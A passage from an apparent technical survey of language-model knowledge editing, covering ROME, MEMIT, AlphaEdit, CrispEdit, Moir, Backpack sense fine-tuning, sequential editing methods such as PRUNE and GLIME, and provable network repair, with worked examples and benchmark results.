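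The same formula can be derived without assuming that pretraining left W at a least-squares optimum, which seems doubtful. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* derives it from the penalty on ‖Δk‖², which aims to preserve whatever the layer currently outputs, whether or not the layer is an optimal memory. This still relies on a more serious assumption, that a small squared change in one layer's output means a small change in the model's behaviour.

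### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys have two coordinates and values are single numbers. In ordinary text, the average square of the first coordinate is 1, that of the second is 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. C is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. Let W = (2, 1) and k\* = (1, 1), so the current value is 3. If the edit should change it to 4, the required change r is 1.

| Method | Update Δ | New value | Average squared change on ordinary keys |
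|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change in weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 0.2525 |
| ROME | (0.0099, 0.9901) | 4 | 0.0099 |
| MEMIT, λ = 10 | (0.0090, 0.9009) | 3.91 | 0.0082 |

For ROME, C⁻¹k\* is (1, 100) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 101, so the update is (1/101, 100/101). Almost all of the change goes into the second coordinate, which ordinary text hardly uses, and the disturbance is about 25 times smaller than the smallest change in weights would cause. MEMIT stops slightly short of the new value to reduce the disturbance further. As λ approaches zero, its update approaches ROME's.

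The methods differ more when the new key lies in a busy direction. If k\* is (1, 0) and its value should rise by 1, ROME's update is (1, 0), which causes a disturbance of 1, about 100 times as large as before. MEMIT with λ = 10 would raise the value by only 0.09, so the edit would probably fail.

### Updates that leave stored keys alone

*AlphaEdit* (2024) turns MEMIT's penalty into a hard constraint. It permits only updates with Δk = 0 for every stored key. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, write its update as

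Δ = RK₁ᵀP ( KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I )⁻¹,

where Kₚ contains the keys from earlier edits and the identity matrix I discourages large updates. The matrix P does the protecting. To build it, AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of C, which are directions in the space of keys. The eigenvalue of each one is the average squared size of the stored keys in that direction. P keeps only the directions with an eigenvalue of zero, known as the null space, and removes the rest.

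If Δk = 0 at every token of a text, the edited layer and everything after it produce the same output as before, so the model's probabilities for that text don't change, however large the update is. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average change.

But in the example no direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the strict version allows no edit. The same is probably true of real models. Keys in Llama 3.1 have 14,336 coordinates, and Kwon and colleagues estimate C for Wikipedia from about 55 million tokens, which is probably enough to use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore also allows edits along directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold. Kwon and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.0005 to 0.02 and used the best one for each model.

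In the example, with a threshold of 0.02, the second direction counts as unused. For k\* = (1, 1), the formula gives an update of (0, 0.5), which raises the value from 3 to 3.5. Without the term that discourages large updates, the update would be (0, 1) and the value would reach 4. Under the (0, 0.5) update, a stored key at (1, 0) keeps its value exactly, but the value of one at (1, 0.1) changes by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.005, no edit is possible. If the new key is (1, 0), AlphaEdit can't change its value under either threshold, because the key lies entirely in a protected direction.

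The threshold determines how much protection remains. Ikram and colleagues think AlphaEdit's edits succeed only with a threshold loose enough to damage the model's other abilities.

### Moving in flat directions

CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues published in February 2026, protects the model's predictions rather than one layer's outputs. It moves the weights in directions in which the capability loss is nearly flat. The quadratic approximation based on the matrix of second derivatives ignores the loss's slope, so it identifies these directions only if the original model is at a minimum of the capability loss, where the slope is zero. Developers rarely train large models to a minimum, and even a model trained that far might not be at a minimum of the capability loss, because the capability set only stands in for the training data.

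CrispEdit deals with the slope by changing the measure of distance, d. For a loss function ℓ, the Bregman divergence between the edited model's output a and the original's output b is

D(a, b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) − ⟨∇ℓ(b), a − b⟩.

The last term is the change in loss predicted from the slope at b, so D is the actual change minus the predicted one. For example, suppose ℓ(a) = a² and b = 3. Moving to 4 raises the loss by 7 instead of the predicted 6, and moving to 2 lowers it by 5 instead of the predicted 6, so D is 1 in both cases. The divergence counts movement in either direction, even if the loss improves.

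For a language model, D is a KL divergence if the outputs are logits, the scores z that the model converts into probabilities. The loss on a correct token y is log Σ exp(z_v) − z_y, summed over every token v. The term z_y is linear, so it cancels out of D, and the rest simplifies to KL( p_θ0 ‖ p_θ ), which doesn't depend on the correct token. CrispEdit's constraint therefore limits the KL divergence over the capability set, much like the constraint that De Cao and colleagues use.

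For small changes in the weights,

D ≈ ½ (θ − θ0)ᵀ G_cap (θ − θ0), where G_cap = average of JᵀH_outJ.

G_cap is the Gauss–Newton matrix. J describes how each output responds to each weight, and H_out describes how sharply the loss curves as the outputs change. The second derivative of an ordinary loss has another term, which contains the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. For D, this slope is zero at the original model, so the term disappears even if the model isn't at a minimum of the ordinary loss.

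The algorithm selects the eigenvectors of G_cap in order of decreasing curvature until they account for a share γ of the total curvature. It then fine-tunes on the edits as usual, but first removes the selected directions from every gradient.

### Making the curvature affordable

G_cap is far too large to store. The matrix that CrispEdit edits in each chosen layer of Llama 3 has 14,336 × 4,096 entries, or about 59 million, so G_cap for that one layer would have about 3.4 quadrillion. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of G_cap with a Kronecker product:

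G_cap ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ggᵀ.

Here a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. Together, A and S have about 222 million entries. The approximation assumes, roughly, that the size and direction of a layer's inputs are unrelated to those of its gradients.

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of its two factors' eigenvalues. Each direction in which the weights can move therefore pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. CrispEdit rewrites the gradient in terms of these pairs, sets the entries with too much curvature to zero, and converts the result back without building the full matrix.

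A is the same statistic as the C in ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, up to scale. The addition is S, which measures how much the model's predictions depend on each output direction. To see its effect, extend the two-dimensional example so that values also have two coordinates, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001 in S. The curvatures are:

| Input direction | First output direction (1) | Second output direction (0.001) |
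|---|---|---|
| First (1) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Second (0.01) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

With a cutoff of 0.02, AlphaEdit permits only the second row, because its cutoff applies only to the inputs. CrispEdit also permits the top right cell, where the input is common but the change in output barely affects the predictions. CrispEdit could therefore change the value for the key (1, 0), which AlphaEdit couldn't, but this helps only if the second output direction matters for the edit.

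Ikram and colleagues checked these approximations on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for the exact calculation. They trained it on handwritten digits, then on pictures of clothing, and measured how well it still recognised digits. K-FAC gave nearly as good a trade-off between learning clothing and retaining digits as the exact Gauss–Newton matrix, which was competitive with the full matrix of second derivatives. Projections based on the inputs alone did worse.

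### Why AlphaEdit's updates are a subset of CrispEdit's

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, CrispEdit permits every update that AlphaEdit permits. Let a_i be the layer's input on the i-th capability example, and take any update Δ that AlphaEdit permits, so that Δa_i = 0 for every i. To a first approximation, the update changes the model's final output on that example by J_iΔa_i, where J_i describes how the final output responds to the layer's output. This change is zero because Δa_i is zero. The curvature in the direction of the update is

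Σ (J_iΔa_i)ᵀ H_i (J_iΔa_i),

where H_i is the curvature of the loss with respect to the final output. Every term in the sum is zero, so the total is zero too. G_cap has no negative eigenvalues, which means that any direction with zero curvature must lie in its null space, and CrispEdit permits it.

The reverse doesn't always hold, since the layer's output can change without affecting the prediction. The paper's summary calls AlphaEdit's set a *strict* subset, but the proof doesn't rule out that the two sets are equal.

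The proof also applies only to exact null spaces, and both methods use approximate ones. With a cutoff of 0.02 for AlphaEdit and 0.005 for CrispEdit, AlphaEdit allows updates in the bottom left cell of the table but CrispEdit does not. The extra freedom in CrispEdit's exact null space also comes with weaker protection. An update in AlphaEdit's exact null space leaves the outputs on the stored examples unchanged however large it is, but an update that is only in CrispEdit's may leave them unchanged only while it is small.

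Ignoring the output side makes no difference to ROME and MEMIT, because they fix the layer's new output in advance. Kwon and colleagues prove that if Δ must produce a given R on the new keys, weighting the disturbance by S as well as A leads to the same best update. CrispEdit can benefit from S because it lowers the edit loss directly instead of fixing a target value first, so it can find a new output in a direction that matters little for other predictions.

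CrispEdit doesn't enforce the limit ε, however. Its algorithm never measures the capability loss during editing and relies on γ instead. The main experiments set γ to 0.9 or 0.7, which leaves 10% or 30% of the estimated curvature in the directions that edits may use. They also use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the steps can move outside the flat directions unless the code projects them again after rescaling. A developer who needs a firm limit would still have to measure the edited model, as Hewitt and colleagues do.

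A second version of the algorithm handles a series of edits by adding the curvature of each finished batch to running averages of A and S. Later updates then avoid directions that matter for earlier edits, and the developer doesn't have to keep the old edit data.

### Which text should the limit protect?

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit all rely on statistics from a sample of text, usually Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues argue that this choice explains why edited models often lose the ability to do mathematics or write code while still answering factual questions well. A model processing encyclopedia articles rarely uses the directions that those skills depend on, so the editing method treats them as safe to change.

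One experiment compared two sources of statistics for MEMIT on OLMo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data is public and only 0.1% Wikipedia. After 2,000 edits with Wikipedia statistics, the model scored 35.2% on GSM8K and 14.0% on HumanEval, a test of writing code. With statistics from the pretraining mixture, it scored 48.5% and 23.8%, but the edits carried over to paraphrases somewhat less well.

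Even the pretraining data may be the wrong reference, because later training to follow instructions changes how models use their internal directions. Most developers don't release the data from either stage. Kwon and colleagues' method, Moir, therefore uses text that the model itself generates. It picks a token at random from the vocabulary, lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens, and repeats this 100,000 times. The keys from these texts are used to compute a new C, which can replace the Wikipedia version in MEMIT or AlphaEdit without other changes.

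Generation starts from a single random token to make the text more varied. When it started from the usual start-of-text marker, the models tended to produce the openings of chatbot replies, such as "Certainly!". Starting with several random tokens also worked less well than starting with one, probably because the models had to continue nonsense. On OLMo 2, the average preservation score was 0.607 with one random token, 0.565 with four and 0.544 with the start marker.

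The largest reported difference was on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which scored 79.9% on GSM8K with Moir and 10.9% with Wikipedia after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch. Kwon and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they warn that a model with very repetitive output might not generate enough text that uses its rarer skills. C is still an average, so a skill that seldom appears in the generated text gets little protection.

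The choice of text may matter less for CrispEdit, which also took its statistics from Wikipedia. Llama 3 scored 73.5% on GSM8K before editing and 76.0% after 3,000 ZsRE edits, and as few as 100 capability examples were enough to preserve its general abilities well. But 3,000 edits is far fewer than 20,000, and nobody has yet compared the two sources of text within CrispEdit, so it is unclear whether using curvature makes up for an unrepresentative sample.

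## How much can be changed within a limit?

Hewitt and colleagues discarded any edited model outside the ball B_ε, so their results give an idea of how much a model can be edited within a strict limit. The experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then, so the scores themselves are mainly of historical interest.

### The Pythia models

The first experiments compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at ε = 0.0001. Hewitt and colleagues chose the settings on one pair of edit and evaluation sets, tested them on another pair, and averaged the success rates over ten runs.

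LoRA did best at almost every model size, and full fine-tuning did worst on average, perhaps because it can't confine its changes to one part of the network. None of the three methods made a meaningful difference on stereotypes or on recently prominent people and things.

Models with less than a billion parameters did very well on the stereotype and gender tests before editing, apparently because they hadn't learned the biases. A model passes the stereotype test whenever it gives the stereotypical word a probability below 0.1%, so a weak model can pass simply because it is bad at predicting the sentence.

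MEMIT did the least harm on the hard negatives, but it succeeded less often than LoRA on the evaluation set. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that LoRA applies edits somewhat too widely and MEMIT too narrowly.

### Telling MEMIT where the subject is

MEMIT scored low partly because of how the edits were formatted. It stores each edit under the key at the last token of its subject, but the canonical examples don't mark the subject, so Hewitt and colleagues gave MEMIT the whole prefix instead. They then repeated the experiment with the subject marked. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the largest Pythia model at ε = 0.0001.

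| Dataset | Subject not marked | Subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Country–capital | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| Company–CEO | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Gender bias | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Stereoset | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Hard syntax | 1.2 | −0.2 |

A likely explanation is that the key recurs in the evaluation texts only when the subject is marked. If MEMIT treats the whole phrase *The capital of Romania is* as the subject, it stores *Bucuresti* under the key for *is* at the end of that phrase. A paragraph about Romanian architecture may never contain the phrase, but it does contain *Romania*. If *Romania* is marked as the subject, MEMIT stores the city under a key that the paragraph is much more likely to produce.

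The limit on average loss was the same in both columns, so it can't be what held MEMIT back in the first column. Marking one word per example raised MEMIT's score on capitals by about 18 points, but didn't help with stereotypes or verb forms, which are further from the factual associations that MEMIT was designed to edit.

### Editing the senses of a word

Hewitt and colleagues then turned to the Backpack, an architecture designed to be easier to modify than a Transformer. Theirs has 170 million parameters. It stores 16 sense vectors for every token in its vocabulary, about 804,000 in all, and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the text so far:

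h_t = Σ α_tjℓ · c(x_j)_ℓ, summed over every earlier token x_j and every sense ℓ,

p_θ(· | x) = softmax(E h_t).

Here c(x_j)_ℓ is the ℓ-th sense vector of the token x_j, and α_tjℓ is its weight. The matrix E turns the sum into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A Transformer inside the model computes the weights from the context, but the sense vectors are the same in every text.

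Sense fine-tuning changes only a few of these vectors. For each canonical example, it scores every sense vector by the weight that vector receives when the model predicts the continuation, minus a multiple of the vector's average weight on ordinary text. It then trains the 5 to 12 highest-scoring vectors for each example and freezes almost everything else, including the Transformer.

For *The capital of Nauru is Yaren*, the method selected sense vectors of *aur*, one of the pieces the model splits *Nauru* into. Training moved them towards the embeddings of *Y* and *aren*, the two pieces of *Yaren*. If this raises the score that one sense vector gives to *Y* by 4, and the Transformer gives that vector a weight of 0.3, the total score for *Y* rises by 1.2, which multiplies its odds by about 3.3.

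The same increase occurs in every text where that sense has a weight of 0.3, whether or not the text calls for the capital. This is the method's main risk, since it has no separate check on whether the edit should apply. It is also the method's strength, because the edit can attach to a word that will recur in natural text, as it can in MEMIT with a marked subject, but here the method finds the word without needing it marked.

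### Gains at three limits

GPT-J has no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues edited the Backpack and transferred the change. For each token, they added

β × (log p_edited Backpack − log p_original Backpack)

to GPT-J's log-probabilities and rescaled the result. They chose β as close to 1 as possible, in steps of 0.1, while keeping the combined model inside the ball. The extra cost is small because the edited and original Backpacks share the same weights α, which take most of the computation.

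The table gives the gain in success rate in percentage points, averaged across the six datasets. Before editing, the average success rate was 29.6% for the Backpack and 40.2% for GPT-J.

| Model and method | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, full fine-tuning | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Backpack, LoRA | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Backpack, sense fine-tuning | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
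| GPT-J, full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, LoRA | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J with the edited Backpack | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

Tightening the limit a hundredfold removed nearly all the benefit of full fine-tuning and LoRA, while sense fine-tuning kept more than half of its gain. At the strictest limit, Hewitt and colleagues improved GPT-J more by applying the changes from the edited Backpack than by fine-tuning GPT-J directly.

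The averages overstate how useful sense fine-tuning was for correcting facts. At the strictest limit, it raised the Backpack's success rate by 12.0 points on gender bias and 10.6 on syntax, but only 2.6 on capitals, 1.6 on chief executives and 0.2 on recent people and things. Gender bias and syntax account for more than three-quarters of the total gain. For GPT-J, the combined model also had its largest advantage on syntax, where it gained 11.9 points and LoRA gained 2.0. On capitals, it gained 4.2 points and LoRA gained 3.5, a difference smaller than the standard error of LoRA's result.

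Even the best results left many failures. GPT-J passed 42.8% of the capital tests before editing and at most 54.0% afterwards, although the edit set contained all the capitals in question. For chief executives, the success rate rose from 13.6% to at most 30.2%.

These numbers show what the methods found, which may be less than the most a limit permits. LoRA gained 16.6 points on GPT-J's chief executives at ε = 0.0001 but only 16.0 at ε = 0.001. Every model inside the smaller ball is also inside the larger one, so loosening the limit can't make the best possible model worse. The reversal must come from the search for settings, which tried only ten combinations for each method on GPT-J, or from random variation between runs. MEMIT's improvement with marked subjects also suggests that the ball contained better models than most methods found.

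### The cost on hard negatives

Sense fine-tuning had side effects at the two looser limits. The table shows the average change in loss on the hard negatives for GPT-J, where positive numbers mean harm.

| Method | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| LoRA | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| With the edited Backpack | 2.29 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

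Two datasets account for nearly all of the 2.29. The combined model's loss on definitions of the social groups in Stereoset rose from 40.13 to 48.58, and its loss on ordinary sentences with the syntax dataset's subjects and verbs rose from 47.00 to 51.83. These losses cover whole continuations with many tokens, but a rise of 8.45 still makes a typical definition about 4,700 times less likely. The model's average loss on web text rose by at most 0.1%, so this is another case of concentrated harm that the ball allows.

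The pattern on the Backpack itself was similar, with average rises of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.0. At the strictest limit, side effects were negligible for both models and sense fine-tuning still had the highest average success rate, so its advantage there is fairly convincing.

### CrispEdit and 3,000 facts

By 2026, researchers were making many more edits to larger models and judging the answers the models wrote. Ikram and colleagues compared CrispEdit, which fine-tunes only in directions where the capability loss is nearly flat, with other editors on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each method made 3,000 edits. A language model judged the answers, with and without a question-answering instruction in the prompt.

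The table gives results for edits from ZsRE, in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

| Method | Success, with instruction | Success, without | Paraphrases, with instruction | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
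| Fine-tuning one layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 43.1 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 18.7 | 7.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CrispEdit had the highest success rates here and did little measurable damage. It took about four minutes once the curvature statistics were ready, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. CrispEdit and ordinary fine-tuning both score 99.1% under teacher forcing, so that test doesn't show CrispEdit's advantage. LoRA scores 93.4% under teacher forcing but only 9.1% when the model writes its own answers.

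Testing only on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, would also have hidden most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. The MMLU score fell only from 69.5% to 69.3%, while scores on the two tests in the table fell by about a third. Small differences between methods mean little, because each benchmark score comes from 200 examples and has a standard error of around three points. CrispEdit's apparent improvement on GSM8K could easily be chance.

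AlphaEdit's edits succeeded more often than CrispEdit's in some comparisons. Without the instruction, AlphaEdit succeeded 73.9% of the time on WikiBigEdit, another set of factual edits, and CrispEdit 28.4%. On CounterFact, the rates were 50.5% and 38.4%. But AlphaEdit had lower general scores, including 37.5% on GSM8K after the CounterFact edits.

The results also depend on γ, the share of the estimated curvature that CrispEdit protects. On ZsRE, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.99 cut the success rate from 80.5% to 37.8%. On CounterFact, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 cut the GSM8K score from 76.5% to 43.5%, and the success rate fell too. The main comparison used settings that were the best or nearly the best on the same edits, so its scores are probably a little too high. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this by tuning on separate data.

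Editing did more damage to a smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit, its IFEval score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%, although GSM8K was unaffected. The edits succeeded 77.8% of the time with the instruction. On Llama 3, CrispEdit still succeeded 77.4% of the time with the instruction after 10,000 edits, compared with 53.5% for fine-tuning one layer and 0.3% for AlphaEdit. Without the instruction, CrispEdit's success rate was only 31.1%.

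CrispEdit's 80.5% can't be compared directly with the few points that Hewitt and colleagues gained. Ikram and colleagues measured retained abilities after editing and didn't enforce a fixed ε, so CrispEdit's models might lie outside even the loosest ball. They also tested direct questions and paraphrases, whereas Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a fact carried over from one simple sentence to a long paragraph. A fair comparison would require running CrispEdit on the canonical examples and measuring its average loss on the same corpus.

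### A limit for each edit or for the total?

All the edits so far arrived together. In sequential editing, they arrive over time, and each one starts from the model that the previous edit produced:

θ_t = Edit(θ_{t−1}, e_t), for t = 1, …, N,

where e_t is the t-th edit, or the t-th small batch of edits. This is closer to how a developer would maintain a deployed model. The final model has to retain the earlier edits as well as its original abilities.

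When a model is edited repeatedly, a limit on unintended change can apply to each edit, relative to the model just before it, or to all the edits together, relative to the original model. Suppose each edit may raise the average loss by 0.01% relative to the model just before it. After N edits, the loss can be as high as (1.0001)^N times the original. If the original loss is 3, it can reach 3.32 after 1,000 edits and 8.15 after 10,000. A rise from 3 to 8.15 increases perplexity from about 20 to about 3,500, which would make the model useless.

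Testing each edit on a fresh copy of the original model gives even less protection, because it misses interactions between edits. Suppose one update raises the loss by 0.0003 on its own. In the quadratic approximation to the loss, 100 such updates raise it by 0.03 if they don't interact, but by 100² × 0.0003, or 3, if they are identical. The approximation would probably become inaccurate before the loss rose that much, but it shows how an editor that looks harmless on single edits can ruin a model after many.

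The other option is to compare every θ_t with the original model. This gives a real limit on the total, though early edits could use up the whole allowance and leave no room for later ones. It also doesn't protect the earlier edits, because a general corpus rarely mentions those facts. A complete sequential setup would therefore need two conditions after each edit:

p_θt ∈ B_ε, measured from p_θ0, and L_i(θ_t) < δ_i for every earlier edit i that is still in force.

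The words "still in force" matter because some edits replace earlier ones. For example, a model edited to name a new prime minister should no longer name the previous one.

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) describes an editor that penalises deviation from both the initial model and a chosen reference mapping, and derives bounds on the deviation over long series of edits. A penalty is weaker than a limit, but it at least measures change from a fixed starting point.

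### What 1,000 edits did

Yang and colleagues tested sequential editing with 1,000 questions from QAEdit, their question-answering benchmark. They made the edits one at a time, then had the final model write its own answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that the final model answered correctly.

| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 | 45.4 | 22.9 |
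| WISE | 19.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

The paper reports an overall result of roughly 10%. It also reports an average of 9.3% for the methods other than FT-M, but the printed scores average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, retained by far the most edits, but it damaged much of the models' other behaviour, with locality scores of 7.2%, 20.4% and 0.4% on the three models. GRACE scored 100% on locality because it stores edits outside the original weights, but it hardly ever produced the new answers.

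No batch size brought any method's success rate on Llama 3 above 30% for 1,000 edits. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, probably because it then calculates a single update that takes every edit into account. FT-M did best with one edit at a time.

In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high and then fell sharply. Later batches had lower success rates from the start, so the model was both losing old edits and becoming harder to edit.

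### Condition numbers and PRUNE

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, explain this decline through the edited weight matrix. After N edits, the matrix is

W_N = W + ΔW_1 + … + ΔW_N.

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in its main directions. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and it indicates how sensitive the matrix is to small changes.

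The argument treats W as a memory in which a key k retrieves a value v = Wk, as ROME does. After an edit, the same key usually retrieves a slightly different value. Ma and colleagues ask how far the key would have to move to retrieve the old value again. They prove an upper bound on this distance, relative to the size of the key, whose first term is

κ̂ × ‖ΔE₁₁‖ / ‖W‖.

Here ΔE₁₁ is a part of the update, and κ̂ is a quantity whose upper bound grows with the condition number. If the update is 0.1% of the size of W, the first term is 2% when κ̂ is 20 and 20% when κ̂ is 200. The remaining terms also grow with κ̂, so an update of the same size can do more harm to a matrix that has already been edited many times.

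The condition number rose quickly when Ma and colleagues edited Llama 2 with ROME, MEND and MEMIT. The smallest singular value barely changed, but the largest kept growing because the updates added up. For MEMIT, the largest singular value of the summed updates was 7.46 after 10 edits, 23.39 after 100 and 935 after 200.

Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks the summed update. If one of its singular values σ̂ exceeds σ_max, the largest singular value of the original matrix, PRUNE replaces it with

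σ_max + log_α(σ̂ / σ_max),

where the constant α controls how strongly it shrinks. With σ_max = 10 and α = 2, for example, a singular value of 80 becomes 13. Smaller singular values stay the same. The idea is that the largest ones mostly contain repeated information, as they would if a developer made the same edit a hundred times.

Of the two kinds of limit, PRUNE uses the one that limits the total change. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 2, scores on general tasks fell almost to zero without PRUNE but stayed close to the unedited model's with it. With MEND, PRUNE helped only up to about 20 edits. In another test, Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of 200 concepts. PRUNE raised the share of edits that survived from 10.1% to 35.8%, and locality from 5.3% to 46.7%.

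The bound is a reason to expect damage, but it doesn't limit that damage as B_ε does. It applies to one small edit to a single matrix at a time and doesn't directly constrain the model's output probabilities. PRUNE also doesn't restrict the summed update until it is as large as the original matrix.

Keeping the condition number stable isn't enough either. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduces MOSE, which multiplies a weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update. This leaves every singular value unchanged, so the condition number can't change. The paper reports that MOSE preserves general abilities well over long sequences of edits, and it tests the edits themselves after 4,000 edits. But replacing W with −W is also an orthogonal multiplication, and it would reverse the sign of every output of the layer. MOSE's results must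 therefore also depend on keeping the edited matrix close to the original, which is one of the method's aims.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, consider the direction of edits as well as their size. They found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the directions with the largest singular values in the original weights, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. They tested their method, REVIVE, which explicitly protects these directions, with up to 20,000 edits.

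### Methods that last longer

CrispEdit-Seq, the sequential version of CrispEdit, made the 3,000 ZsRE edits in 30 batches of 100. It succeeded 71.1% of the time with the instruction and 72.8% without it, and the model still scored 74.0% on GSM8K. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning succeeded 3.6% and 0.9% of the time, and the model scored 6.5% on GSM8K. Without the instruction, CrispEdit-Seq did better on all three datasets than the version that made all the edits together.

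The result depends on a detail that Ikram and colleagues can't fully explain. CrispEdit-Seq normally computes the curvature of earlier edits over both the question and the answer. A version that used only the answers and larger batches of 500 had a 12% success rate with the instruction.

GLIME, from *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, protects earlier edits by retraining on three of them at each step and by removing from each new gradient the directions that earlier updates used. It also trains on pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated prompts, to preserve the model's general behaviour. The table shows results, in percent, on generated answers after 1,000 single edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

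| Measure | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 60.4 | 83.0 |
| Rephrased questions | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 43.4 | 63.3 |
| Questions with several steps | 7.9 | 18.4 |
| Locality | 20.9 | 37.9 |

The response pairs mattered mainly for using the facts. Without them, the success rate on edited facts was still 82.6%, but the multiple-choice score fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Removing the retraining on earlier edits mainly affected success on edited facts, which fell to 65.7%, while the multiple-choice score fell to 53.1%. In a longer run, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME remained much more stable up to 5,000. However, GLIME's locality score was 37.9% after 1,000 edits, so it was far from leaving the model's other behaviour unchanged.

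The longest sequences are far longer than this. *More Edits, More Stable* tested its method on up to two million edits, in batches of 100, and reports that the method remained effective. The number of edits doesn't show how useful they are, though. UltraEdit is also meant for very long sequences. In the CrispEdit comparison, it preserved Llama 3's general scores, but only 20% of its 3,000 ZsRE edits succeeded when the model was given the instruction and answered freely.

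How many edits a model can take also depends on their content. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests edits that are longer passages of text, and scores how closely the model's answers match the reference. When the sequence grew from 500 to 1,000 edits, its own method's scores fell by 1.0 point on rephrased questions and 2.3 on the original ones. The scores for MOSE, which had held up on short facts, fell by more than 11 points on both.

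Several edits to the same subject seem harder still. In methods such as ROME, these edits all have nearly the same key, so each update is likely to interfere with the others. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for this case and tests it on sequences of 5 to 40 edits. On Llama 3.1, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

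## Can the effect of an edit be guaranteed?

The success rates and damage scores so far come from running edited models on samples of inputs. Some researchers instead try to prove what an edit does. Such a proof can support three different claims:

- The edited model gives the required output on each input in a list.
- It gives the required output on every input in a region, which may contain infinitely many points.
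- Its outputs outside that region are the same as before.

A developer can check an edit on a list of examples by running the edited model on each one. For such a list, a proof can also show that an edit of a certain kind exists, or that none does. Running the model can't check an edit over a whole region of inputs, or over everything outside it, because no finite number of runs covers them all.

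Most of this work concerns small networks that classify images or steer aircraft. Their inputs are lists of numbers that can vary continuously, whereas prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so the results only partly apply to language models.

### The smallest change that satisfies a list

*Incorrect by Construction* (Papusha, Wu and colleagues, 2020) starts with two lists of inputs, one on which the network's output should change and one on which it should stay the same. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, then either finds changes to the network's biases (the constants added in each layer) that satisfy both lists or proves that none exist. In one experiment, the method made a digit classifier read a particular 1 as a 7 while keeping its answers on ten other images the same. The guarantee covered only those eleven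 images, and accuracy on other images of 1 fell considerably.

SMT solvers become very slow as networks grow. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to use linear programming instead, which is much faster. The obstacle to using linear programming is that changing a weight has two effects. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so changing a weight changes both how much a unit contributes and which inputs switch it on.

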